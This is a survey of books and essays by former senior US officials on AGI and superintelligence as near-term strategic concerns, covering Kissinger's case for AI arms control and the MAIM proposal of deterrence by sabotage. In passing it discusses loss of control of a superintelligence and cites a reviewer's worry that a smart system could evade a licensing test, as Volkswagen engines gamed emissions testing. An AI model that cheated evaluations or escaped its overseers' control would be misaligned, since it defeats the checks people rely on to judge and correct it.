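# Books and Essays by Former Senior Officials on AGI as a Near-Term Strategic Reality

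## Who the authors are and what they mean by AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks. Researchers disagree about exactly where that line falls and how close AI is to crossing it. Since 2018, and more often since 2023, former statesmen, national security advisers, commanders and heads of government commissions have written books and essays that treat AGI as a question of state power that governments may face within years. Most of the authors are American, and most write with the US-China rivalry in mind. Their proposals range from arms control to sabotage.

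Henry Kissinger, secretary of state under Presidents Nixon and Ford, came to the subject early. In *How the Enlightenment Ends* (2018), an essay for The Atlantic, he described researchers as trying to build a "generally intelligent" AI able to carry out tasks in multiple fields. He expected algorithms to drive more and more human activity, though they would not reveal the reality behind their results. In *What Begins After the End of the Enlightenment?* (2019), the philosopher Yuk Hui read the essay as a call for a new philosophy, now that machines were overtaking the human reason on which the old one rested.

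### What the terms mean

Kissinger's phrase sets a low bar. A chatbot that drafts contracts and debugs code carries out tasks in multiple fields, so AGI by that wording arrived some years ago. Analysts at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, use a stricter definition, in which AGI typically means a system that performs a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above the level of human experts (CNAS, 2025). Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, set the bar higher still in a Wall Street Journal article that the political scientist Henry Farrell quotes in Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism*. Schmidt wrote of systems equal to the world's top scientists, and thought they would probably arrive by the end of the decade. These definitions describe three different events, perhaps years apart, so a forecast of "AGI by 2030" is of little use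 to a minister unless the forecaster specifies which one it refers to.

Writers also define "superintelligence" differently. Dan Hendrycks, Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), use the word for AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The political scientist Michael Mazarr uses a looser definition in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, where he includes a system that performs thousands of functions as well as humans do, and some of them dramatically better. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would call much of what he describes AGI.

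Most of these works connect AGI to superintelligence through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, so each advance helps produce the next. CNAS described the concern that this transition could be rapid, possibly over before anyone noticed it had begun. The first state to reach superintelligence might then hold a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for lasting dominance over all other states. It might also lose control of the system.

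Four other terms recur in these books and essays. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Compute is the chips and data-center capacity that developers use to train and run such models. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run or alter it. Diffusion is the spread of existing AI into everyday use in an economy, a military or foreign markets.

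Cyber operations show why the choice of definition matters. In March 2025 Jim Mitre, a vice president at RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the US government, testified before a Senate subcommittee on cybersecurity. In his testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre 2025), he asked the senators to imagine that an AI company announces a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of humans. Suppose the model programs superbly but does little else well, and cannot run a laboratory or plan a military campaign. It would fail the test of "most cognitive tasks" and so would not be AGI, but an intelligence service could still use it to hunt for flaws in an adversary's software on a scale that no human staff could match.

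Mitre presented this as an AGI problem. Richard Danzig, secretary of the Navy under President Clinton, starts from the same premise but doubts the concept of AGI. He explained in a July 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, that AI is "spiky", advancing quickly in some skills and slowly in others. He argued that AI already automates both repairing software and attacking it, and that whoever moves first gains a large but temporary advantage. A government that moves early can fix its own systems before anyone attacks them, or plant exploits in an opponent's. An official who asks only whether AGI has arrived will answer no, and may lose that advantage.

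By June 2026, frontier systems were already rapidly expanding what both cyber attackers and defenders could do, according to Galvin (2026) in *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*, a news release from the US National Academies. That holds whether or not anyone calls those systems AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) distinguishes between demonstrating a capability, deploying it and transforming society, which may happen at quite different times. A model might find software flaws in a test years before a navy uses it to patch the software on its ships, and a single date for "AGI" would hide that gap.

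### The offices they held

Two of the authors worked directly with presidents. Kissinger was national security adviser from 1969 to 1975 and secretary of state from 1973 to 1977, and he kept writing about AI until his death in November 2023. Jake Sullivan was President Biden's national security adviser, a post that does not require Senate confirmation but has influence comparable to a cabinet secretary's.

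Danzig, Mark Milley and Jack Shanahan all worked at the Pentagon. Danzig spent years at the Navy and sits on RAND's board. Milley, a retired Army general, was chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the highest post in the US armed forces, until 2023. Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, is the only one of the three whose main job was running AI programs. He was the first director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which the Defense Department set up in 2018 to bring AI into use across the services.

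Schmidt is often mentioned alongside Kissinger, but his government posts were advisory, so he could recommend policy but not decide it. According to *The Bridge Builder*, Northrop's (2022) profile for The Wire China, he sat on President Obama's council of science advisers, then became the first chair of the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon on technology, and from 2018 chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). His experience of running a large organization came from Google.

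Hendrycks and Wang had held no senior office when they wrote their paper with Schmidt. Hendrycks directed the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Wang was chief executive of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI developers. Only Schmidt had any official standing, as an adviser, though the paper is sometimes taken for the view of the national security establishment.

### The works in order

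- June 2018: Kissinger, *How the Enlightenment Ends*, in The Atlantic, on what machine reasoning does to human reason.
- March 2021: the NSCAI's final report, on American readiness for AI and competition with China.
- 2021: Kissinger, Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher, an MIT dean, *The Age of AI*, a book on how AI will change human life.
- October 2023: Kissinger and Graham Allison, a former assistant secretary of defense, *The Path to AI Arms Control*, in Foreign Affairs.
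- August 2024: Milley and Schmidt, *America Isn't Ready for the Wars of the Future*, in Foreign Affairs.
- November 2024: Kissinger, Schmidt and Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, *Genesis*, a book that appeared a year after Kissinger's death.
- January 2025: Sullivan's parting interview with Axios.
- March 2025: Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, *Superintelligence Strategy*.
- By July 2025: Danzig (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Cybersecurity, and National Security*, a RAND paper on a government unready for AI's effect on cybersecurity.
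- July 2025: Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, a Foreign Affairs essay by a former State Department planner and a RAND researcher.
- August 2025: Schmidt and Selina Xu, in the New York Times, against a fixation on AGI.
- January 2026: Sullivan and Tal Feldman, *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, in Foreign Affairs, on planning for several possible AI futures.
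- 2026: Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, a RAND paper that tries to turn a polarized argument into concrete strategies.

### What the 2021 commission claimed about AGI

The NSCAI's report is the only official document on that list, and people now cite it as an early warning about AGI, though it was mostly a warning about something else. A 2018 defense bill created the commission, and members of Congress and the secretaries of defense and commerce chose the commissioners (The Washington Times, 2021). The commission delivered its report on March 1, 2021, and all 15 commissioners approved it, according to Horvitz, Young and colleagues (2021) in *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence*.

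Slow adoption of AI alarmed the commissioners. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and vice chair Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, wrote that America was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the AI era. They wanted the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies "AI-ready" by 2025, and they asked for a White House council on technology competitiveness and $40 billion for federal AI research. They took seriously China's ambition to overtake the United States in AI within a decade. The letter does not use the term AGI.

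In *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, the technical chapter of the NSCAI's report, the commissioners described AI's competencies so far as narrow and deep, and fundamentally unlike those of humans. They wrote that even the most capable systems lacked common sense. They listed more general AI among the frontiers of research but did not claim that AGI was near. They also called for work on value alignment, which means keeping an AI system's goals in line with those of the people it serves.

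NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (January 2021) was blunter. It explained what AGI meant, predicted an enormous effect on the economy and security if anyone achieved it, and judged the necessary breakthroughs "decades away and in no way guaranteed", while urging the United States to keep working toward them. The 15 commissioners approved different wording in March. In both versions they conceded that AI was hard to forecast, noting that five years earlier few people would have predicted machines that write almost like humans. Four years later, the commission's chairman co-wrote a strategy for superintelligence.

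### What former office is worth as evidence

Former officials' work on AGI gets attention that a computer scientist's paper on the same subject probably would not. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, told Northrop that the NSCAI's report avoided the usual fate of being shelved "because of who wrote it, how it was written and the topic." Former officials know the people who now hold their old jobs. After the commission closed, Schmidt continued much of its work through a nonprofit with the same executive director. Former officials can also publish in Foreign Affairs, which policymakers read and where four of the works above appeared.

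In January 2025, with three days left as national security adviser, Sullivan phoned the writers of Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column with what they called a "catastrophic" warning. In their summary, the next few years would decide whether AI led to catastrophe and whether China or America prevailed. Failure could put lethal weapons in many more hands, disrupt jobs on a mass scale and spread a great deal of misinformation. He thought the incoming president should try to work with China's leader on a global framework for AI. He also said that he was no "AI doomer" and believed the country could seize the benefits if it managed the risks.

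The published interview with Sullivan contains no intelligence finding and no date for AGI, although his warning can sound like a hint at something classified because Axios introduced him as a man with wide access to the world's secrets. The interview also gives a good reason for caution about how much that access can tell him. Sullivan pointed out that AI, unlike atomic weapons, space technology or the early internet, has developed in private companies, outside government and its security clearances. A national security adviser in 1955 could know things about the hydrogen bomb that no outsider knew. An adviser in 2025 could see intelligence on Chinese chip purchases, which bears on who is ahead, but whether the next training run will produce a far more capable system depends on experiments inside a company. If the company's executives brief him, he is passing on their estimate.

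Danzig told ChinaTalk that there was far too little real AI expertise at senior levels, and that the companies at the center of the technology were not substantially integrated with national security. Companies may well reach AGI before any government does, as The Washington Times (2025) noted in its account of Mitre's testimony, so officials need to find out what private developers are building. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment (2023), a foreign policy think tank, cautioned that nobody can prove or rule out a future superintelligence, and that claims about it rest on assumptions and inference.

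The authors' experience in government still makes their views useful. Much of a national security adviser's job is acting on inference about what may happen, and someone who has been through a crisis with Beijing knows things about how governments react that an AI engineer does not. Sullivan's or Milley's view of what China would do if it feared an American breakthrough therefore deserves close attention. But their old clearances add very little to their estimates of how soon the breakthrough will come, which are better judged by the public evidence they cite.

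### The positions

Kissinger and Allison want the United States and China to negotiate limits on AI, as the nuclear powers eventually did on warheads. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect rivals to sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance and want to base deterrence on that threat. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Milley, Shanahan and Danzig worry most that armed forces will adopt AI too slowly, whatever happens with AGI. Chorev and Predd want Washington to prepare for an AGI crisis without first settling whether or when one will come. Only months after *Superintelligence Strategy*, Schmidt and Xu argued that the United States should worry less about reaching AGI and more about using the AI it already has. Several former Chinese officials urge restraint and cooperation between the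 two powers, and Mazarr, on the American side, proposes mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

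## Kissinger's case for AI arms control

Before he took up arms control, Kissinger asked in 2018 for a presidential commission of eminent thinkers on AI. He complained that governments, when they considered AI at all, cared more about its uses in security and intelligence than about its effect on the human condition. By November 2022 he was focused on security himself. He told an audience at Washington National Cathedral that if the leading powers did not find ways to limit AI, "it is simply a mad race for some catastrophe", as the columnist Ignatius reported in *Why Artificial Intelligence is Now a Primary Concern for Henry Kissinger*.

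His argument, pieced together from five works, runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems reach conclusions that people cannot reconstruct.
2. Rival states avoid war partly by knowing what the other side can do.
3. AI capabilities are hard to count or verify, so rivals will know less about each other.
4. Rivals should therefore start talking before the technology matures.

### From a board game to a summit

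Kissinger's first premise came from the game of Go. At a conference in 2015, he heard a speaker describe a program that was learning Go by playing against itself. AlphaGo soon beat the world's best players with moves that no human had conceived. Kissinger feared that AI would reach the goals people set for it but be unable to explain how. He and Schmidt later found a better example in medicine. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Malcolm and Carolyn Wiener Annual Lecture on Science and Technology* (2021), an event about their book *The Age of AI*, Schmidt described halicin, an antibiotic that MIT scientists found by having software search 100 million compounds. Kissinger pointed out that the scientists knew the drug worked but not why.

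The second premise comes from the Cold War. *The Path to AI Arms Control* (Kissinger and Allison, 2023) recalls a US intelligence estimate from around the time of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis that Soviet retaliation might kill 62 million Americans even if an American first strike succeeded. Such an estimate gives a president a strong reason not to strike first, but analysts can produce one only if they can find and count the other side's missiles.

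AI makes such estimates much harder. Nuclear technology, Kissinger told the Council, "was large and could be counted". Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie (2024) gave the fullest account of the problem in *War and Peace in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a Foreign Affairs essay. They expected companies and countries to "go dark", publishing no research or publishing fake results to mislead rivals. They also doubted that anyone could be sure of a lead, since a bigger model is not better at everything and one breakthrough could reverse the order. They thought this uncertainty would lead leaders to assume the worst and put speed and secrecy ahead of safety. A state with superintelligence might use it to sabotage a rival's program, as the Stuxnet worm is thought to have ruined Iranian centrifuges. Four months later, Schmidt and two other co-authors proposed MAIM, which relies on the threat of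 sabotage.

Inexplicable AI and hidden AI are separate problems, though Kissinger and his co-authors tend to treat them as one. A government can hide a model that it understands well, or let an inspector see one that nobody understands. A model that nobody understands may be harder to negotiate over, because even an honest government could not tell its rival what the system would do in a crisis.

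In *The Age of AI*, Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher began from the two Cold War strategies for avoiding catastrophe, deterrence and disarmament, according to Gizmodo's *AI Could be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons*. They wanted the major powers to start a dialogue without waiting for a crisis, and to compete within "verifiable limits". In a passage that Gizmodo quoted, they wrote that each side should know "in general terms" what the other was doing. They opposed a halt to military AI by the United States and its allies. Schmidt told the Council that the most urgent subject for talks was any system that might start a war by itself because it had misread a warning. He said humans may not have time to decide in a fast cyberwar.

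By October 2023 the proposals were much more specific. Kissinger had visited Beijing that July, and he and Allison wanted President Biden and President Xi to discuss AI privately at the Asia-Pacific summit in San Francisco the following month. An advisory group of American and Chinese scientists, not formally endorsed by either government, would prepare the next round of talks. In the United States, a national commission would propose mandatory safeguards, including stress tests for extreme risks before companies released new models. In the longer run, countries with advanced AI programs would negotiate an international framework and an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programs.

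Kissinger and Allison rejected the stronger proposals of the time: Elon Musk's call for a six-month pause, the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's call for abolition and the psychologist Gary Marcus's call for control by a global body. They wrote that each would require leading states to give up some sovereignty, and that no great power had ever forgone a technology it feared a competitor might use to threaten its survival. The second claim is too strong, because President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, when Kissinger was his national security adviser, though the United States could still rely on nuclear weapons. Later events support Kissinger's point about verification. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, which had no inspection system, and secretly kept making them. It is unclear, however, how an agency with real inspection powers would avoid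 the sovereignty objection that Kissinger and Allison raised against Marcus's proposal.

### Where AGI enters, and when

Kissinger's 2018 essay is mostly about game-playing programs, search engines and chatbots, and it uses the phrase "generally intelligent" only once. His timing for the spread of algorithms was vague ("within a measurable time period"), and his only forecast with a number was that driverless cars would be common within a decade. He also wrote that AI "establishes its own objectives", as if it already did, but AlphaGo's programmers gave it the objective of winning.

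Schmidt treated the same ability as a future threshold. At the Council event he said that, in his opinion, computers would begin to set their own objectives in fifteen years or so (about 2036), which is roughly what he meant by general intelligence. He said the West was in a race to build it, and thought the race could lead to something like another nuclear arms race. In the book, he and his co-authors had called this only a possibility because they did not know when it might happen.

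Two years later, after ChatGPT had appeared, Kissinger and Allison wrote that restraints had to be in place before machines began setting their own objectives. They reported that some experts thought machines were likely to do so within five years. They did not use the term AGI, but they described the same threshold as Schmidt had, and the expected date had moved from about 2036 to about 2028. They did not name the experts or cite a study for the new date.

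The 2024 works introduce superintelligence, which Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie defined in the Foreign Affairs essay as a hypothetical AI more intelligent than a human. They gave no date for it. They reasoned that whoever got it first would want to stop anyone else from getting it, and would expect a rival to think the same way. Schmidt and Mundie finished *Genesis* at the dying Kissinger's request, The Washington Times (2024) reported. The book argues that Washington needs a negotiating process with Beijing like the one it maintained with Moscow, according to Russia Matters' *AI in the Context of Great Power Competition* (2024). At a Harvard event on the book, covered in the same article, Schmidt said that even a lead of a few months could grow, and Allison warned that the side falling behind might attack first.

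The case for talks does not really depend on AGI, because unexplained results, weak estimates and hidden programs are already problems with software that picks targets or hunts for flaws in networks. Kissinger said as much in 2021, when he called general intelligence a special challenge but probably not a unique one. AGI makes having no agreement more dangerous, but it also makes an agreement harder to reach, because a government that expects to win a decisive race has little reason to accept limits. Schmidt showed the difficulty at the Council. He wanted talks with China before a tragedy, but he also wanted to make sure the United States reached general intelligence first.

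### How well the nuclear analogy holds

Kissinger campaigned about AI as he once had about nuclear weapons, but he called AI a "totally new problem", as Bove (2023) reported in Fortune. He and Allison accepted that the differences between the two technologies were at least as significant as the similarities, and named three. Allison continued to defend the comparison after Kissinger died. In *National Insecurity of AI*, Allison (2024) called nuclear weapons the most recent case in which scientists and strategists had tried to manage a technology that let governments kill millions.

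Kissinger and Allison conceded that private companies are building AI, whereas governments built the bomb. They expected the companies, in a "gladiatorial struggle" with one another, to give too little weight to national interests. In arms control, a president can therefore promise a rival only what he can make companies do, which is a good reason to start with mandatory rules at home, as they proposed. Yet they also took comfort in a voluntary safety pledge that seven companies had made at the White House that July, which is odd given how they expected companies to behave.

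Kissinger and Allison also conceded that AI is hard to count. Cold War treaties limited missile launchers and other physical objects, while the essence of AI, they wrote, is "conceptual". They may have conceded too much, because training the most capable models takes a great deal of compute, and inspectors could count the chips that provide it. Kissinger and Allison themselves relied on this need for compute when they called the United States and China the only two AI superpowers, and they wanted regulators to track the computing capacity needed to train such models.

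Counting chips would reveal little about military power, though, because Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie expected that many small, specialized systems might neutralize a large one, like drones against an aircraft carrier. Testing the software directly also has a weakness, which Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy pointed out in *Artificial Intelligence and Galileo’s Telescope*, his review of *The Age of AI* for *Issues in Science and Technology*: a smart system could evade a licensing test. Volkswagen's engines did this by meeting emissions limits only in testing mode, and a government hiding a weapon would have a much stronger motive to cheat than a carmaker.

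A complete ban on military AI therefore looks hopeless. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) gives another reason: civilians developed the technology and use it for many other things. Still, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Lamberth and Scharre thought governments could take steps now to improve the chances of later agreements. At Harvard, Schmidt and Allison chose a narrow target, a ban on weapons that strike without human approval. Most governments can see the appeal of that, but compliance would be very hard to check because the approval requirement would be in a drone's software, which satellites can't photograph as they can a missile silo.

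The third difference is speed. Kissinger and Allison thought AI was spreading too fast for lengthy negotiations, so the two superpowers had little time to act. They drew a parallel with the shared interest of Washington and Moscow in keeping the bomb from everyone else, which led to the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty of 1968. The United States and China might well agree that neither wants terrorists to have an AI that can design viruses. But *AI, arms control and the new cold war*, published in The Strategist, noted that Washington's export controls of October 2022 target China, and doubted that Beijing would help build a nonproliferation regime while Washington was enforcing them. The Soviet Union, by contrast, already had its own bomb when it helped keep others from getting one.

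Kissinger and Allison said less about the timing of arms control agreements. The United States proposed international control of atomic weapons in 1946, when it was the only country that had them, and the Soviet Union refused. The first treaties they cite that limited the superpowers' own weapon systems date from 1972, 27 years after Hiroshima, when each side could already destroy the other. This history is good evidence that equally matched rivals who fear each other can negotiate, but much weaker evidence that rivals can do so while both still hope to win, as the rivals Kissinger wanted to negotiate do. His best precedents are smaller agreements. He and Allison wrote that even while each superpower was seeking superiority, the two agreed informally not to interfere with each other's surveillance, and they banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere.

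Some of the later treaties have also failed. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, by analysts at the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, notes that the United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019 and that Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023. Kissinger and Allison list both treaties among the achievements of arms control without mentioning this. The paper still argues that the logic behind the treaties could make the AI race safer.

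Kissinger himself gave perhaps the best reason for pessimism about AI arms control. At MIT in 2019 he said that with AI "the other side's ignorance is one of your best weapons", according to MIT Technology Review's *AI arms control may not be possible, warns Henry Kissinger* (2019). A nuclear power gains by showing its missiles, since a hidden arsenal deters nobody. But if an AI capability works only while the enemy doesn't know about it, disclosing it in a negotiation makes it useless. Kissinger still took this worry seriously in 2021, when he said that governments would be afraid of teaching an adversary things the adversary had not yet developed.

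### What the reviewers said

Meredith Whittaker, faculty director of the AI Now Institute, and Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, attacked *The Age of AI* in The American Prospect (2021). They argued that the book mystified AI by describing it as nearly divine, when the systems companies sold were brittle and biased. They attributed the recent advances mainly to data and computing power that a few large companies controlled. In their view, calling AI inevitable took away the public's choice about whether to adopt it, and treating the companies as vital to national security supplied arguments against regulating them or breaking them up. They saw the book as a companion to the NSCAI's report and noted that most of the book's examples, including AlphaZero, AlphaFold and Google Translate, came from Google or companies it had bought.

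The tally of examples is awkward for a book co-written by a former head of Google, although the book also emphasizes halicin and GPT-3, which came from elsewhere. The charge of mystification also has some merit, since Kissinger claimed in 2018 that AI chose its own goals. But Whittaker and Suchman did not discuss the proposal for talks with rivals, and most of what they wrote does not count against it. Even if a public rejects facial recognition, two armies can still race to build better targeting software. Their main disagreement with Kissinger is about the rivalry itself, which they thought he and his co-authors were reviving from the Cold War for the industry's benefit.

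Rotenberg also called the book determinist, and thought that Kissinger's doubts of 2018 had vanished from it. Doug Henwood, writing in The Nation, thought they had mostly vanished, though some "Kissingerian gloom" remained. He thought the book accepted the claims of AI's promoters as fact, and he endorsed a comparison of GPT-3's intelligence to that of an old typewriter. This part of the criticism has aged badly, now that frontier models are changing what cyber attackers can do. *The Case Against the Case Against AI* (Quillette, 2022) instead criticized the book as too alarmist. It described machine learning systems as sophisticated counting machines, and called the proposal for negotiations on the scale of the nuclear treaties mistaken.

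Other readers were more favorable. The political scientist Nye (2021) called the book fascinating and agreed that the risks were best addressed early. In *Book Review*, written for the US Army War College, Glenn (2023) found little that was new to specialists but thought the book's points about national security worth considering. *Genesis* similarly divided reviewers. Publishers Weekly called it "warmed-over", while American Diplomacy's *Artificial Intelligence, Hope, and the Human Spirit* (2025) praised its vision of international cooperation.

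Kissinger has a better defense than Schmidt against the charge of serving large firms. The 2023 essay, which Schmidt did not co-write, calls for mandatory safeguards and warns that companies will neglect the national interest. Schmidt told the Council that he had publicly ridiculed Europe's draft AI regulation because he thought it would kill the industry there, but he agreed with Kissinger that computer scientists should not be solely in charge.

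The objection about verification is more serious, and Kissinger's best answer to it came at the same event. He defended arms control more as a way for the two sides to educate each other than as a way of counting weapons. By thinking through how someone might cheat, he said, they had discovered ways of preventing catastrophe. Talks of that kind can begin before anyone knows how to inspect a data center. Kissinger remembered seminars at Harvard, MIT and Caltech where academics worked out the concepts that arms controllers later used. In 2021, he said, the United States had nothing comparable for AI and had not begun such talks with China.

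## The proposal to deter superintelligence by threat of sabotage

Kissinger hoped that the United States and China would negotiate limits on AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect the two powers to restrain each other even without a treaty, because each can sabotage the other's AI projects and has good reason to. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), and it is the unconventional part of a three-part strategy. The other parts are nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors, and competitiveness, which covers chips, drones and the economy.

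Hendrycks explained the proposal's timing that March in a Lawfare podcast, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI*, by Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja (2025). He said that models that reason step by step were improving quickly at software engineering, and that China had come much closer to the United States, so an American strategy could no longer assume a large lead. He also wanted officials to have "something lying around" when AI became urgent for them.

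### The argument step by step

The core argument runs as follows:

1. AI systems that do AI research could take a state to superintelligence quickly, perhaps within a year.
2. That state will either keep control of the superintelligence or lose it.
3. If it keeps control, it can dominate its rivals. If it loses control, it endangers everyone.
4. Rivals can foresee both outcomes and can see the project coming.
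5. Rivals can sabotage the project before it finishes.
6. A bid for dominance therefore invites sabotage, and a state that expects sabotage will hold back.

The argument starts from recursive self-improvement, which the paper calls an "intelligence recursion". Hendrycks gave a rough illustration to Frazier, the podcast's host. He said OpenAI had perhaps 200 researchers. If it suddenly had 100,000 world-class researchers in the form of software, each working 100 times as fast as a person, they could in theory do the work of ten million people. The real speedup would be much smaller, since the copies would have to share the company's chips and wait for experiments to finish, but even a small fraction of the theoretical speedup would alarm a rival.

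The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, a summary from Hendrycks's own organization, gives the clearest account of the dilemma about control. A state with a superintelligence could use it to undermine its rivals' security, or lose control of it and undermine everybody's. Hendrycks told Frazier that a superintelligence might find a way to track nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers, or design a missile defense that works. Either would weaken a rival's ability to strike back after a nuclear attack, which is what mutual assured destruction depends on. He also pointed to Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, by his account the three most cited AI researchers, who all think loss of control might happen.

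This dilemma is the strongest part of the argument, because a rival doesn't have to know which outcome to expect. A Chinese planner will want to stop an American project whether he thinks its engineers are competent and fears domination, or thinks they are reckless and fears an accident. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Hendrycks and Schmidt reversed the example for American readers. If Beijing pulled ahead of the American labs and reached the verge of superintelligence, they argued, the United States would be in deep danger whether or not Beijing could control the system, and might reasonably threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centers. They expected Xi Jinping to do the same if the positions were reversed, and Vladimir Putin too. Russia has little chance of building superintelligence first, but a country that is far behind can still sabotage another's project.

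The dilemma leaves out the possibility that a government could keep control of a superintelligence and use it with restraint, or share the benefits. But its rivals would have to trust a promise that nobody could enforce once the superintelligence existed, and few governments would stake their survival on that.

An AI that threatens the nuclear balance would provoke sabotage, and so would a project that is about to hand AI research over to machines. AGI alone would not necessarily provoke it. Hendrycks, like Danzig, often finds it more useful to talk about particular capabilities. He did not think a model with expert knowledge of viruses would lead one superpower to sabotage another, because both would want to keep such a model from terrorists, just as they had reason to agree to a ban on biological weapons.

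Hendrycks said the echo of mutual assured destruction (MAD) was mostly an allusion, and the two mechanisms differ. Under MAD, a country deters an attack by promising to retaliate afterward, when retaliation can no longer save it. Under MAIM, a country threatens sabotage that would itself prevent the outcome it fears. That should make the threat easier to believe, at least where the sabotage is easy to carry out and likely to work.

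### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly hostile ways to stop a rival's project. It begins with espionage, since a government must know what its rival is building before deciding whether to interfere. The next step is covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers make a model turn out worse than its developers expected. Like Kissinger, they compare this to the Stuxnet worm. If covert methods fail, a state can move to open cyberattacks on a data center or its power supply, and then to physical strikes. The top of the ladder includes threats against targets unrelated to AI, and wider hostilities.

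*Superintelligence Strategy* says physical strikes would probably be unnecessary, and Hendrycks told Frazier they would be "pretty needless". Much of the proposal's appeal depends on this. A president would probably hesitate until too late if bombing were the only way to stop a Chinese project, but might act on much weaker evidence if a cyberattack could delay it.

The lower rungs have a drawback as deterrents, though, because a threat restrains only those who know about it. If a training run fails and its engineers blame a software bug, the sabotage has delayed the project, but the other government has learned nothing about its rival's resolve. The Soviet Union built a system to launch its missiles even if a first strike had killed its leaders, but kept it secret, so it could not deter anyone.

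A state might try to protect its data centers from sabotage by burying them. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that this would add years and enormous cost, and that the data centers would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. Rivals could also see the construction and act before the chips were running.

### What would keep the standoff stable

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that deterrence has to be actively maintained. It cites the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which Washington and Moscow limited their missile defenses. Each side agreed to stay vulnerable, because a side that felt safe might be tempted to strike first. For AI, the equivalent is to keep large projects exposed enough that rivals can stop them with as few casualties as possible.

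The first condition is that governments communicate the escalation ladder clearly, so that each knows which projects will provoke the other and how it is likely to respond. Otherwise one side might mistake a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. "Superintelligence Strategy" also recommends that states develop better cyberattacks against AI projects, so that nobody has to resort to missiles. In TIME, Hendrycks and Schmidt also asked for more surveillance of adversaries' AI programs.

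Another condition is that companies build data centers away from cities. Hendrycks told Frazier that a saboteur could stop a data center by disabling the power plant beside it, and that if the plant also served a city, the attack would hurt the city's residents too. He borrowed the Cold War idea of city avoidance, in which the nuclear powers aimed at each other's military bases instead of population centers. Remote sites are practical for training a model, since users don't need to be nearby, but they suit everyday AI services less well because distance slows the responses.

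Transparency is the hardest condition to meet. A data center running a chatbot for office workers looks much like one training a superintelligence, and a nervous rival might attack both. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to open their projects to some inspection. They suggest that an AI inspector could examine code on site and report only whether the project was building something destabilizing, without revealing secrets. They present this as speculative, and each government would have to trust the inspector, which may be no easier than trusting the other government.

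Hendrycks took the preference for openness further than most security officials would. He told Frazier that the United States was "basically an open book" on AI and that Chinese intelligence could easily see what its leading labs were doing. He did not want the labs to try to secure themselves against a superpower, because he thought the attempt would take years, drive out foreign researchers and, if it succeeded, make the standoff less stable. He cited as a precedent the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let each other's unarmed aircraft photograph their territory. The treaty's history is less encouraging than he implied. President Eisenhower proposed the idea in 1955, but the Soviet Union refused, and governments signed the treaty only in 1992, after the Cold War had ended.

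### Why not a Manhattan Project

A congressional commission called in 2024 for a government program modeled on the Manhattan Project, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a 'Manhattan Project'*. Hendrycks and colleagues reject the idea because, they write, it assumes rivals will accept "an enduring imbalance or omnicide" when they could act to prevent both. They argue that a crash program would provoke the attacks and escalation its supporters hope to avoid.

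They also think nobody could hide a modern Manhattan Project. Hendrycks told Frazier that satellites would spot a trillion-dollar data center in the desert, and that people would notice if several hundred leading researchers went missing. Soviet spies infiltrated the original Manhattan Project despite wartime secrecy, and the American nuclear monopoly it produced lasted about four years. Staffing would also be difficult, since many of the best researchers in American labs are Chinese nationals. The government could exclude them and lose much of the talent, or admit them and risk leaks.

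Both halves of the paper, the case against a Manhattan Project and the case for MAIM, depend on the prediction that Beijing would act. If it would not, the threat of sabotage would restrain nobody, and a Manhattan Project would be much less likely to start a war, though it could still end in a loss of control.

The objection to a state project also applies to private ones. To Beijing, an American company on the verge of superintelligence would look about as dangerous as an American government project. Hendrycks did not expect companies to stop voluntarily, and told Frazier he assumed they would go as fast as they could. Rejecting a Manhattan Project would therefore remove a provocation without ending the danger, so *Superintelligence Strategy* also proposes deterrence.

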